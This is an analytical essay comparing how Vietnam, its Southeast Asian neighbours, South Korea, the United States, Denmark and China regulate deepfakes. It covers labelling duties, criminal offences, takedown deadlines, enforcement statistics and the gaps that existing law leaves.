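Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietcetera's *Vietnam Is The First South East Asian Country* notes that no other country in the region had passed an AI law. Much of the law promotes the industry through funds, training programmes and support for companies.

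Article 11 sets out the labelling duties, according to the government's English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026). Providers of AI systems must mark generated sound, images and video so that software can recognise them. Deployers must clearly label content that imitates a real person's appearance or voice or recreates a real event. They must also notify the public if AI content could confuse people about whether an event or person is authentic, a duty that ought to cover an invented chairwoman.

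Vietnam's government set out the law's details in Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*, viewers must see the label before or when they reach the content. Edits that only improve quality need no label, and films can carry the label in the credits. If several people worked on a video, whoever releases it to the public is responsible for the label. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

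A "deployer" under the law is someone who uses AI professionally, commercially or to provide a service. The schoolboy who shares a fake nude for fun therefore has no duty to label it, though a boy who sells such pictures might. A label would hardly help the girl anyway. Article 7 also prohibits erasing or falsifying a mandatory label, a problem that other countries have mostly ignored. If the satirist has to label her clip, a stranger who cuts off the label and reposts the rest breaks the law, regardless of his opinion of the chairwoman.

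Article 7 also prohibits some deepfakes directly. It bans simulating real people or events to deceive "intentionally and systematically", but only where this causes serious harm. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology describes the ban more broadly in *Law on Artificial Intelligence establishes a mechanism to control high-tech fraud* (2026), as an absolute ban on using AI to impersonate or deceive people. A single fake call that costs a pensioner a month's income may not qualify under the article's wording, but another clause prohibits using AI for any illegal act, and fraud is already illegal.

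### The penalties behind Vietnam's law

The AI Law sets no prison terms or fines of its own. Under Article 29, violators face administrative sanctions or prosecution, depending on how serious the violation is, so police must turn to other laws for the penalties. The Penal Code's offence of obtaining property by fraud carries up to life imprisonment, which is more than adequate for the swindler in the chairwoman's case.

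Chu and Nguyen, in *Regulating deepfake*, list other Penal Code articles that can apply, including humiliating another person (Article 155), slander (156), illegally putting information on a network (288) and spreading "debauched" material (326). They think these offences work badly because AI may have generated the fake without the help of the person who spread it. That objection is weak for slander, because Article 156 also covers people who spread what they know to be false. Their other objection, that the articles are hard to apply to fakes of invented people, is stronger.

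In Vietnam, most people who post false content face a fine. A decree in force since 1 July 2026 sets fines of 20 million to 30 million dong (about US$794 to US$1,190) for sharing false or defamatory information that harms an organisation's reputation or a person's honour, according to Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news* (2026). False information that causes public panic or hinders officials carries a fine of up to 50 million dong. Officials can impose fines quickly, without a trial.

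Vietnam can also still prosecute jokes under its older offences. When people shared AI images mocking traffic police, VietNamNet's *Authorities caution against AI trend mocking traffic police* reported that they risked a fine or, in serious cases, up to seven years in prison under Article 288. The AI Law does not prevent such a prosecution, even if the person has labelled the image.

Vietnam's government wants more specific penalties. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed a decree that would penalise people who make and spread AI fakes, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). Related proposals would require foreign platforms to remove harmful content within 24 hours of an official request and hold the administrators of social media groups responsible for members' posts. The ministry's draft Penal Code revision would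 add an offence of disseminating deepfakes, according to Index.vn's *Penal code amended proposed new cybercrime offenses*.

The National Assembly reviewed the draft code in August and planned to adopt it after 20 October 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vietnam* (2026) urged the Assembly to reject the revisions because they would tighten restrictions on speech. The deepfake offence might be an improvement if prosecutors used it instead of Article 331, on abusing "democratic freedoms", because it would at least specify what it prohibits. Prosecutors could still use the broader articles against posts that the deepfake offence did not cover. In November VietNamNet reported another new statute, the Law on Data Security, which bans using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order.

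### The rest of the region

Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Brunei rely almost entirely on general law. Brunei and Myanmar have penal codes based on the Indian model, so both can charge swindlers with cheating by personation. Myanmar also punishes online defamation under its Telecommunications Law and passed a broad Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Cambodia uses its 2009 criminal code and has been drafting a cybercrime law for more than a decade. Its legislature was also considering a data protection bill in 2025, according to de Leon. Of the existing offences in these countries, the one that best describes a deepfake is in Laos's 2015 cybercrime law, which punishes people who harm others by editing images, sound or video without permission.

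In January 2025, the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes all four countries, endorsed the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*. The guide lists deepfakes, impersonation and fraud among the risks of generative AI, and recommends that governments promote ways to show where content came from, such as watermarks. It is voluntary, creates no offences and gives victims no legal claim. Its most practical use would be to persuade members to accept the same technical marks, so that platforms in Thailand could read labels applied in Vietnam.

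| Country | General law available | Newer law in force | Law pending in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Cheating, forgery, obscenity; Communications and Multimedia Act s 233 | Online Safety Act 2025 | Cybercrimes Bill 2026, passed and expected to apply from early 2027; AI Governance Bill |
| Singapore | Cheating, false representation, forgery; 2019 falsehoods law | Ban on fake candidates; wider intimate-image offence; Online Criminal Harms Act; Online Safety Commission | Further online harms for the commission to handle |
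| Philippines | Estafa, cyberlibel, identity theft; Data Privacy Act | No deepfake statute; election commission rules for the 2025 campaign | House Bills 9465 and 3214 |
| Indonesia | ITE Law art 35; personal data law art 66 | New criminal code, January 2026, with no deepfake offence | Two presidential regulations on AI |
| Thailand | Fraud, defamation; Computer Crime Act ss 14 and 16 | Emergency decree on online scams, 2025 | Draft AI Act |
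| Vietnam | Fraud; Penal Code arts 155, 156, 288, 326 and 331 | AI Law and Decree 142; higher fines for false posts | Revised Penal Code with a deepfake offence; police ministry decree |
| Cambodia | Criminal code: fraud, forgery, defamation | No deepfake statute | Cybercrime and data protection bills |
| Laos | Penal code; 2015 cybercrime law on edited images and sound | No deepfake statute | None known |
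| Myanmar | Cheating by personation; online defamation | Cybersecurity Law 2025, not specific to deepfakes | None known |
| Brunei | Cheating by personation, forgery, defamation | No deepfake statute | None known |

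## Have deepfake statutes outside the region worked better?

Deepfake statutes elsewhere have made some cases easier to bring, but nobody has shown that any of them has reduced the number of fakes. South Korea has the best figures, and they seem to follow publicity and police effort more closely than the wording of the law. The United States has used existing law alongside new statutes, some of which its courts have struck down. Denmark's proposed right to one's own likeness is still a bill.

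### South Korea punishes possession and viewing

In 2020 South Korea criminalized making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, with a maximum of five years in prison, according to *War on deepfakes* (Loheswar, 2024). Prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the deepfake, so a man who kept it to himself could not be convicted. In September 2024 the National Assembly removed that requirement, raised the maximum to seven years, and made it a crime to possess or watch a sexual deepfake, with up to three years in prison. The man with the unshared video of the chairwoman on his laptop would be guilty in South Korea if the video were sexual, and so would a friend who knowingly watched it.

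Abbas and colleagues report that South Korean police received 812 reports of sexual deepfakes in the first nine months of 2024 and apprehended 387 suspects, against about 16 arrests in 793 cases over the preceding three years. The new law cannot explain the rise, because the Assembly voted for the amendments in late September and they took effect in October. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a baseline.

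The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Police counted 156 reports in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024. These add up to 793, so the two periods overlap. About 515 of the 812 reports must have come in August and September 2024, when the press exposed Telegram groups whose members swapped fake nudes of students, teachers and soldiers, and the police set up a task force. Korean police "apprehend" everyone they identify as a suspect but "arrest" only those they hold in custody, so comparing 387 apprehensions with 16 arrests overstates the improvement.

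Two sets of figures continue past the amendments. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) gives the police figure for 2025, from a crackdown that lasted about a year. *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, 2026) gives the number of videos sent for review to the Korea Communications Standards Commission, the media regulator.

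| Period | Sexual deepfake cases recorded by police | Deepfake sex videos sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 160 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 180 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 1,202 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 1,553 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | No figure | 17,378 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the number of videos sent to the regulator nearly quadrupled, while police cases rose by only 15%, probably because victims saw little point in going to the police. After the scandal, police received more than 250 reports a month in August and September 2024. The rate then fell to about 130 a month for the rest of the year and stayed there in 2025. The amendments did not start the rise, and there is no clear sign that they ended it. The 2025 figure may also include people who only possessed or watched a fake, which was not previously a crime, so the total could have stayed steady even if fewer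 people were making fakes.

The regulator's figures fell by about a third in 2025, the first full year of the tougher law. Deterrence may be part of the reason, but people may also have stopped looking for fakes once the scandal faded. The figures then rose again, and if the rest of 2026 matches its first eight months, the total will be higher than in 2024. The most likely cause is that image generators became easier to use, and the threat of prison was not enough to offset this.

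Sentences have also often been well below the maximum, according to an analysis of decisions from 2020 to 2024 that Abbas and colleagues cite. Nearly all of those cases predate the amendments, so they are little evidence of how courts have sentenced since. Judges could impose long sentences under the older law. In October 2024 a Seoul court gave ten years to the main defendant in a case about fakes of women from Seoul National University, and an appeal court later reduced the sentence to nine.

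More than 90% of deepfake suspects in South Korea's 2025 crackdown were in their teens or twenties, and a Seoul police officer, Cho Seung-no, said that many had treated the pictures as entertainment to share with friends. A seven-year maximum sentence can hardly deter a boy who does not know he is committing a serious crime, and a juvenile court is unlikely to impose it. Age is not the whole explanation, however. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reported the arrest in September of a Seoul policeman accused of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. He had allegedly continued for more than two years, through the scandal and the change in the law.

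Getting evidence from abroad is a larger obstacle than the wording of the offence. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to 58% of them. An official at the regulator said overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests and there is no practical way to compel them. The regulator then asks Korean internet providers to block the material, which stays online elsewhere. Mr Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, as the Council of Europe invited it to do in 2023.

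The Korean offence still serves the schoolgirl much better than the alternatives, because prosecutors do not need to argue that the picture damaged her reputation, as Japanese prosecutors did for actresses, or that it offended public morals. Whether the offence prevents further pictures is a separate question.

### An old telephone law and a cloned president

The United States offers a rare comparison of the two approaches within one country. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording.

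The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, responded by applying a 1991 statute that bans most calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February, eighteen days after the calls, it ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial". This stretched the statute very little, since the word fits a cloned voice better than it fits most of what the drafters could have had in mind. The rule also applies when the voice belongs to no real person, because it depends on the consent of the person who answers the phone. It would therefore cover a robocall in the voice of the invented chairwoman, to whom many other provisions do not apply.

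The ruling's main advantage was speed, but it is less secure than a statute. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law in civil cases. A judge could therefore reject its reading on AI voices, though few probably would.

The ruling came too late to apply to Mr Kramer's calls, and the commission did not need it. In September 2024 it fined him $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller identification, because the calls had appeared to come from a former chairwoman of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million in a settlement. Neither penalty depended on whether a cloned voice was a forgery or whether any voter had believed it.

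New Hampshire also prosecuted Mr Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, both old offences, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Mr Biden was not on the ballot and the recording never named him.

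Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked. Supporters of deepfake statutes can fairly say that the elements of the old offences gave the defence something to attack. New Hampshire has since created an offence of using deepfakes fraudulently, which could not apply to earlier calls. But a new statute that banned only fakes of candidates, as Singapore's does, could also fail if the person in the recording was not formally standing. Old law was used successfully to fine Mr Kramer, but he told reporters that he would not pay, so it may not have cost him much.

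### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

For intimate images, Congress passed a new statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025. It made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that almost every state already had criminal rules on deepfakes, so the Act often adds a federal charge to a state one.

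The Act's duties on platforms are the larger change. Since 19 May 2026, a website or app that carries its users' material must remove an intimate image, and duplicates of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), a consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. A girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her can request its removal from a covered platform without finding out who made it or waiting for the police, but the platform duties don't apply to copies on her classmates' phones.

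Early enforcement included warning letters from the FTC to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a photograph. The platform rules govern what a service does after someone reports a picture and do not ban software for making one, so the FTC complained that the companies had no process for victims to request removal. It stated in each letter that this was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and seized websites that had published faked nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site closes it but does not show how many of its pictures remain on other sites.

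It is too early to know whether victims get pictures removed faster than before. To find out, researchers would need the number of requests, the share that platforms met in time, and the share that concerned lawful images. The last figure matters because platforms risk a penalty for leaving an image up, while the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. President Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Act covers only intimate images, but free-speech groups took the remark as a hint of how people might abuse it.

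### Pennsylvania's digital forgery

Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence is the most useful American comparison for the forgery sections in Malaysia and Singapore. In force since September 2025, it covers anyone who makes or distributes a realistic fake of a real person's appearance or voice, either intending to defraud or injure someone or knowing that the fake will help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the fake is part of a scheme to take money or property.

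The legislature kept the purpose of forgery law but dropped the requirement that a document be false about who made it. The offence therefore covers a fake video of the chairwoman confessing, presented as if a waiter had filmed it, because the video misrepresents what she said. It also covers someone who makes the clip for a swindler and never posts it. It exempts satire, and it does not cover a video of an invented chairwoman, because the person depicted must be real.

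On paper, Pennsylvania's statute solves several of the problems that prosecutors in Kuala Lumpur would face. There is little evidence of how it works in practice, and the state does not appear to have published a count of prosecutions. Many of the frauds would have been crimes under the state's older law, so even a long list of convictions would not show which cases that law would have missed and in which prosecutors just preferred the newer charge.

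### California's election laws in court

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, and federal judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez held that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other let people sue over materially deceptive content about candidates and elections, and he held that it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

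The case began with Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had used AI to make a mock campaign advertisement in which Vice-President Kamala Harris appeared to call herself a diversity hire. He had labelled it a parody. California allowed parody with a disclaimer, but the disclaimer had to be as large as the largest other text in the video and stay on screen throughout, which Mr Kohls said would fill his whole screen. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, the judge called the law a hammer where California needed a scalpel, and thought critics could answer most fakes by saying they were fake.

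Southeast Asian courts would not reason in quite this way, because American judges demand an exceptionally strong justification for any law that singles out speech by its content. The practical point about labels applies more readily to the region. A legislature can exempt satire but make the exemption useless by requiring a label that spoils the joke. The European Union's lighter disclosure rule for evident satire avoids this.

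A similar fight has started over the software itself. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, thinks people should shun such apps, but he also thinks the Minnesota law is so broad that xAI has a good case. Legislators who want to ban the tool rather than punish its misuse have to define it in a way that excludes ordinary photo-editing software.

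The American examples show the risk of judging statutes by their text. New Hampshire lost at trial despite having applicable offences, and California could not keep the laws it had written for deepfakes. Legislators have had an easier time with intimate images, partly because almost nobody argues that fake nudes contribute to public debate.

### Denmark's right to a face

Nine Danish parties agreed in June 2025 to amend the Copyright Act so that people could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. The right was not yet in force in autumn 2026, though news coverage sometimes treats it as existing law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had expected it to start in July 2026. In June 2026 the IP Helpdesk (2026), a European Commission service for businesses, still called the rules proposed. B.T.'s *Kulturminister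 vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported in October that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped a new bill would take effect at the turn of the year.

The Danish proposal differs from the Korean law in almost every respect. According to Stones Law, people who share a deepfake would face neither fines nor prison under the 2025 agreement. The person depicted could demand its removal, and the authorities could fine a platform that refused. Victims could seek compensation under Denmark's ordinary civil rules. The right would not depend on nudity, defamation or financial loss, so both the schoolgirl and the chairwoman could use it, even against the flattering investment pitch.

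An Indian lawyer, Akshata Kamath, told de Leon that the protection would last for 50 years after the person's death and extend to foreigners. Such a rule might have given Lee Kuan Yew's family a way to object to the synthetic video of him. The bill would still allow satire, parody and political criticism unless the material is misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). That limit could cause trouble because someone will have to decide when satire has become dangerous misinformation.

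David Haskell, a lawyer in Phnom Penh, objected in de Leon's article that copyright rewards people for creating original works, and nobody creates their own face. He is right about the theory of copyright, but the Danish drafters had a practical reason for using it. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes platforms act on notices about illegal content, including material that infringes copyright. A victim's notice has to explain why the content is illegal, and the amendment would supply the explanation. Because the EU procedure covers anything illegal under national law, Denmark could also have put the same right in a privacy statute. If a country such as Malaysia copied the Danish right without an equivalent procedure for notices, victims would have a claim but no quick way to use it.

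The bill has no enforcement record, so it cannot yet support any claim that a likeness right works better than a criminal offence.

### Labels in China

China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, apply to far more content. The Measures for the Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Companies must add labels that users can see, hidden labels in a file's metadata, or both. The measures rely on other laws for punishment.

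In November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced action against a batch of mobile apps over labelling but did not say how many. In April 2026 it named three platforms that had failed to comply: the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI. All three belong to ByteDance, which created TikTok. Abbas and colleagues report that the regulator issued warnings and ordered the platforms to correct the failures. Its broader campaigns have produced much larger totals, but these mix labelling with other breaches, so they don't measure compliance with the labelling rules.

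The three named cases show that the regulator checks large domestic companies and is willing to embarrass them, but not that fewer people are deceived. The regulator's leverage over ByteDance does not stop a swindler from using a foreign or home-made generator, or from cropping out the label. The Chinese state can also inspect and pressure its companies in ways that Thailand or Vietnam could not easily use against Meta or Google.

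Police in China still rely on older offences to pursue individuals. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash. They presented the case as an early use of China's first rules on synthetic media, but accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a notoriously broad public-order offence that the new rules neither replaced nor narrowed.

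### What 409 instruments have in common

These countries are part of a rapid worldwide increase in legislation. The dataset that Abbas and colleagues compiled at the National University of Singapore grew by 11 laws, bills and policies in 2016, 46 in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 71 in 2025. Binding laws rose from 205 to 271 in the last two of those years. Of the 409 entries, 282 were in force, and the team could not establish the status of 42.

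The newer measures name particular harms more often than falsehood in general. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of measures with provisions on elections rose from 9% to 31%, and the share with provisions on child safety rose from 14% to 50%. Measures also now target platforms more often than individual creators. Punishment is still the most common tool. Across the dataset, 70% of instruments allow fines and 59% allow imprisonment, while 41% allow officials or courts to require removal. Only about 6% of the binding laws centre on the rights of an identifiable victim, and about 4% on labels or other proof of origin. Governments have only recently begun to legislate for the schoolgirl's need for fast removal.

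About a quarter of the instruments let a public body decide whether a statement is true, as Singapore's falsehoods law does. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down one of these, a set of rules for an Indian government unit that would have identified "fake, false or misleading" information about the government's own business. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others had challenged the rules, and the unit never began work. In November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down another, a criminal offence of spreading false information. In both cases the judges were concerned that the provisions were too broad or unclear and that safeguards on official power were weak.

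Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that two cases are too few to establish a rule. Counts of struck-down laws also miss any law that nobody can challenge before an independent court. The study found that no court had invalidated any of the platform laws in its dataset by the end of 2025, and suggests that laws about a company's systems avoid some of the conflict that arises when officials judge truth. But the dataset leaves out state and provincial laws, including California's platform law, which Judge Mendez struck down in August 2025.

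## Which harms does no existing offence reach?

Politicians who ask for a deepfake law usually say that existing law has gaps, but they may mean different things. Sometimes no offence covers the conduct. Sometimes one does, but prosecuting the offender does not give the victim what she needs. And sometimes the police have a suitable offence but cannot find the offender or prove the case. A new offence fixes the first problem but does little about slow remedies or missing evidence, although legislators often present it as the answer to those too.

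Some claims that no offence exists are wrong. Malaysia's law on sexual offences against children already covers AI-generated material, although each case depends on its facts, as Alhadjri and Yap reported in *Deputy minister* (2026). The law punishes making, possessing and selling such material, so a boy who made fake nudes of a 15-year-old classmate and kept them on his phone would already be committing a crime. The Philippines' 2022 law on child sexual abuse material expressly includes computer-generated images. It is harder to say whether an existing offence applies when the person depicted is an adult.

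### Fakes that nobody shares

Singapore already punished people for possessing an altered intimate image without the subject's consent. The 2025 amendments added an express offence of intentionally producing one, according to The Straits Times' *When a deepfake image becomes real harm* (2026), an opinion article by the law lecturer Ben Chester Cheong. If the man with the unshared video of the bank chairwoman had made a sexual video of her instead, he would probably be committing two offences in Singapore, one by producing it and one by possessing it. Mr Cheong mentions a man who allegedly generated a nude image of a woman and later hid cameras at her workplace. One case is not enough to conclude that the first act leads to the second, but police who find such an image can now charge the person who made it before any further offence occurs.

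Malaysia's cybercrime bill covers only people who share intimate images. However, the Film Censorship Act 2002 makes possessing an obscene film an offence, with up to five years in prison, and Malaysian prosecutors have often used it against people with pornographic videos on their phones. A fake sexual video of the chairwoman would be an obscene film whatever software made it, and the offence does not depend on whether she consented. A still picture probably would not count, because the Act is about moving images. Under these two laws, the gap is therefore probably limited to people who keep fake still images without sharing them.

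Indonesia and the Philippines have laws against sexual images taken without consent, but these laws were written with cameras in mind. Indonesia's 2022 law on sexual violence punishes people who record or photograph someone sexually against that person's will. Someone who uses an AI generator to turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image has arguably done neither. The Philippine voyeurism law of 2009 has the same weakness. The Philippine Safe Spaces Act of 2019 is more useful to victims because it covers sharing sexual images online without their consent, but it does not cover someone who keeps the images private. Thailand and Vietnam punish people who make or store obscene material about adults only if they intend to trade or spread it.

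If the laptop holds only the chairwoman's fake confession and its owner does not mean to defraud or injure anyone, he has committed no crime in any of these six countries, and few people would want to criminalise this.

### A face used without loss or insult

Suppose an admirer posts a realistic deepfake of a chairwoman singing a love song well. She hates it, but nobody loses money or thinks less of her, and no fraud, forgery or defamation charge fits.

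Article 32 of Vietnam's 2015 Civil Code, which predates AI image generators, gives people a right in their own image. Anyone who uses a person's image generally needs their consent, and a court can order the user to withdraw or destroy it and pay compensation. Indonesia's 2014 copyright law bans advertisers from using a person's portrait without written consent, but it defines a portrait as a photographic work, which may exclude a generated face. Data protection law in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines probably also requires advertisers to get the person's consent, but it does little against an individual who uses the image for personal reasons.

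Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 will let victims sue over "inauthentic material abuse". In one of the Act's illustrations (Singapore Statutes Online, 2025), somebody edits a photograph of a car hitting a pedestrian, replacing the car's number plate with the victim's. This counts as a fake of the victim's conduct, although she does not appear in the photograph. Clearly labelled material does not count. Publishers have a defence if they acted reasonably or had good grounds to believe that the victim consented.

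### An invented voter

A week before an election, a TikTok video shows an AI-generated grandmother saying that a party has cut her pension, although the party has made no cuts.

In Singapore, the man who made the video of the grandmother may have committed a crime under the 2019 falsehoods law. Anyone who knowingly spreads a false statement likely to influence an election faces up to five years in prison, or ten if they use a fake account. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) points out that the Act does not apply to deepfakes that make no factual claim. If the grandmother only weeps and says she is frightened, a minister would have to argue that the video falsely presents her as a real person.

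Two other countries have existing offences that cover the video. Indonesia's Article 35 applies because the video's maker wants people to regard it as authentic, and Thai election law prohibits candidates and others from deceiving voters to win their support.

Malaysia and the Philippines have narrower election offences. Malaysia's covers fraudulent tricks that stop people from voting freely, and the Philippine code covers false messages about matters such as the postponement of an election. A fake official who announces that voting has moved to Tuesday therefore commits an offence in both countries, but the man behind the grandmother probably does not. Section 23 of Malaysia's cybercrime bill would not change this, because it requires intent to commit another offence. He could also have printed the same lie on a leaflet, so a law covering only AI would leave most of the gap open.

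### Tools that undress photographs

A programmer who sells an app for removing women's clothes from photographs makes no pictures himself. He can be guilty of abetment only if his customers commit a crime that he intentionally aids.

Singapore's new offence of producing an intimate image therefore also affects the seller. Each customer who makes a fake nude of a colleague commits a crime, and an advertisement inviting them to do so is good evidence of the seller's intent. In Malaysia, a customer who makes such a still image of an adult but doesn't share it probably commits no crime, so the seller has no offence to abet until someone shares one.

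Malaysia's bill also has an offence of misusing devices. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, it carries up to seven years in prison for people who produce, sell or distribute programs designed for cybercrime, such as hacking kits, and who intend cybercrime. A prosecutor could argue that an undressing app is designed for the bill's intimate image offence, but the defence would answer that the app only makes pictures, whereas the offence consists of sharing them. The prosecutor's argument would be weaker against a general image generator such as Grok, whose makers can point to its many ordinary uses.

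Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill may set rules for such companies. The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. The Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand do not appear to have an offence aimed at these tools.

### Hours, days and months

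Many victims in Singapore told the government that they just wanted the content removed quickly, and that they found the courts complex and expensive, according to gov.sg's *What is the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill (OSRA)?* (2025). How long they wait for removal depends heavily on whom they ask.

| Route | Time | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| Report to X as a copyright breach (2024 test) | About a day | Removal |
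| Report to X as non-consensual nudity (same test) | More than three weeks | Image still online |
| Valid report to a platform, in a 2025 Singapore study | About five days or more | Some action |
| Singapore court order under the harassment law | Sometimes 48 hours | Order to stop or correct |
| Singapore legal notice to a large platform, since June 2026 | 6 to 48 hours | A response |
| Indonesian ministry's order to a platform | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent | Removal |
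| Malaysian police, Kulai school case | 15 days from arrest to guilty plea | A finding of guilt; copies remain |
| Indonesian police, fake presidential aid | About two months to the first arrest | A suspect |

The first two rows come from an audit of X that The Straits Times described. The researchers reported the same kind of AI-made intimate image both as copyright infringement and as non-consensual nudity, and the type of complaint apparently made a difference of weeks. This was probably because an American platform that ignored a valid copyright notice risked a lawsuit, while in 2024 it faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a victim's complaint about a fake nude image. Criminalising the image would not have changed the platform's incentives, but giving the platform a deadline and a penalty might have.

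Singapore now sets deadlines for twelve large services, including Telegram, WhatsApp and X, to respond to a victim's notice, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*. They have six hours if the image shows exposed genitals or, for a woman, breasts, 24 hours for other intimate images, and 48 hours for other harms. A court must award at least S$5,000 for each intimate image, but a platform's liability is capped at S$500,000 per case, according to *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026).

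The Online Safety Commission has no deadline for deciding a case. Each of its directions sets a deadline for the recipient to comply, Singapore's digital ministry told parliament (MDDI, 2026). *Young victims of doxing among 200 cases* (Koh, 2026) reports that, in the commission's first month, a pornographic website complied with a direction to remove an intimate recording. That is encouraging because such a site has little reputation to protect, but one case doesn't show how often sites comply.

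The commission's orders also have limits that issuing them faster would not remove. They block material only for users in Singapore, and MDDI said that platforms decide for themselves whether to remove it elsewhere. The commission can extend an order to identical copies on six services, but these do not include Telegram, where South Koreans swapped fake nudes. Before the commission opened, copies of fake nudes of Singapore Sports School students kept resurfacing even after the police intervened, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

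Malaysian victims have no comparable deadline to enforce. Nazreen Nizam, who runs the Women's Aid Organisation, welcomed the cybercrime bill in June but asked for urgent takedown procedures and clear duties on platforms. The bill lets courts order restitution to victims, according to The Star's *Investigation part is crucial for cybercrime, say stakeholders* (2026), but that helps only if someone is prosecuted and convicted.

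### Finding the person responsible

A victim in Singapore can ask the commission to help identify an anonymous abuser within 12 months of when the harm began or the victim discovered it. The commission can also order the largest platforms to collect identifying information that they do not already hold. These powers ought to work against a classmate with a second Instagram account, but a professional who uses a stolen phone number and hides his IP address will be much harder to find.

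Under section 114A of Malaysia's Evidence Act, courts presume that the registered subscriber to a network published whatever came from it, unless the subscriber proves otherwise. They presume the same of a person whose name or photograph appears on a publication as its owner. This is useful against a troll who denies running his own page, but awkward for victims of impersonation. If a swindler opens an account with a chairwoman's name and photograph, courts presume that she published his posts until she proves otherwise.

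When the offender is abroad, the police may need mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another. Azmi & Associates note that Malaysia's bill will not remove that need. A new offence can help with tracing only by making this assistance easier to obtain. Under the 2004 treaty on legal assistance among Southeast Asian states, a country must generally refuse a request about conduct that would not be a crime under its own law. Cheating is a crime everywhere, so this rule does not block requests in scam cases. But a country may have to refuse a request about fake nudes of an adult if it has no matching offence. Countries therefore benefit from criminalising the same core conduct, even if each already has its own charge for it.

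### Proving that a recording is fake

Police need to know that a recording is fake, and sometimes who made it. According to INTERPOL, the Philippines' cybercrime centre has a tool that can detect a deepfake video in 30 seconds, and the Malaysian police have one that compares voices. Some forces in the region cannot afford such tools and use free ones that are not very accurate. Even a correct result seldom identifies the maker, and the result of a tool that is wrong one time in twenty would, alone, leave a criminal court with a reasonable doubt.

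There is usually other evidence. The chairwoman can testify that she never made the confession, and investigators may find the genuine speech that somebody took her face from. Malaysia's commercial crime police have stressed that they need victims to come forward and authenticate material. The problem is greater when the person depicted is dead or refuses to testify.

Most of the region's rules on electronic records predate deepfakes. In Malaysia, a party can have a computer-produced document admitted by showing, through a certificate or a witness, that the computer produced it in the course of its ordinary use. The judge then decides how much weight to give it, and may consider whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent the facts. Under Singapore's Evidence Act, courts presume that a device of a kind that normally works properly did so on the occasion in question, unless the other side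 produces enough evidence to raise a doubt.

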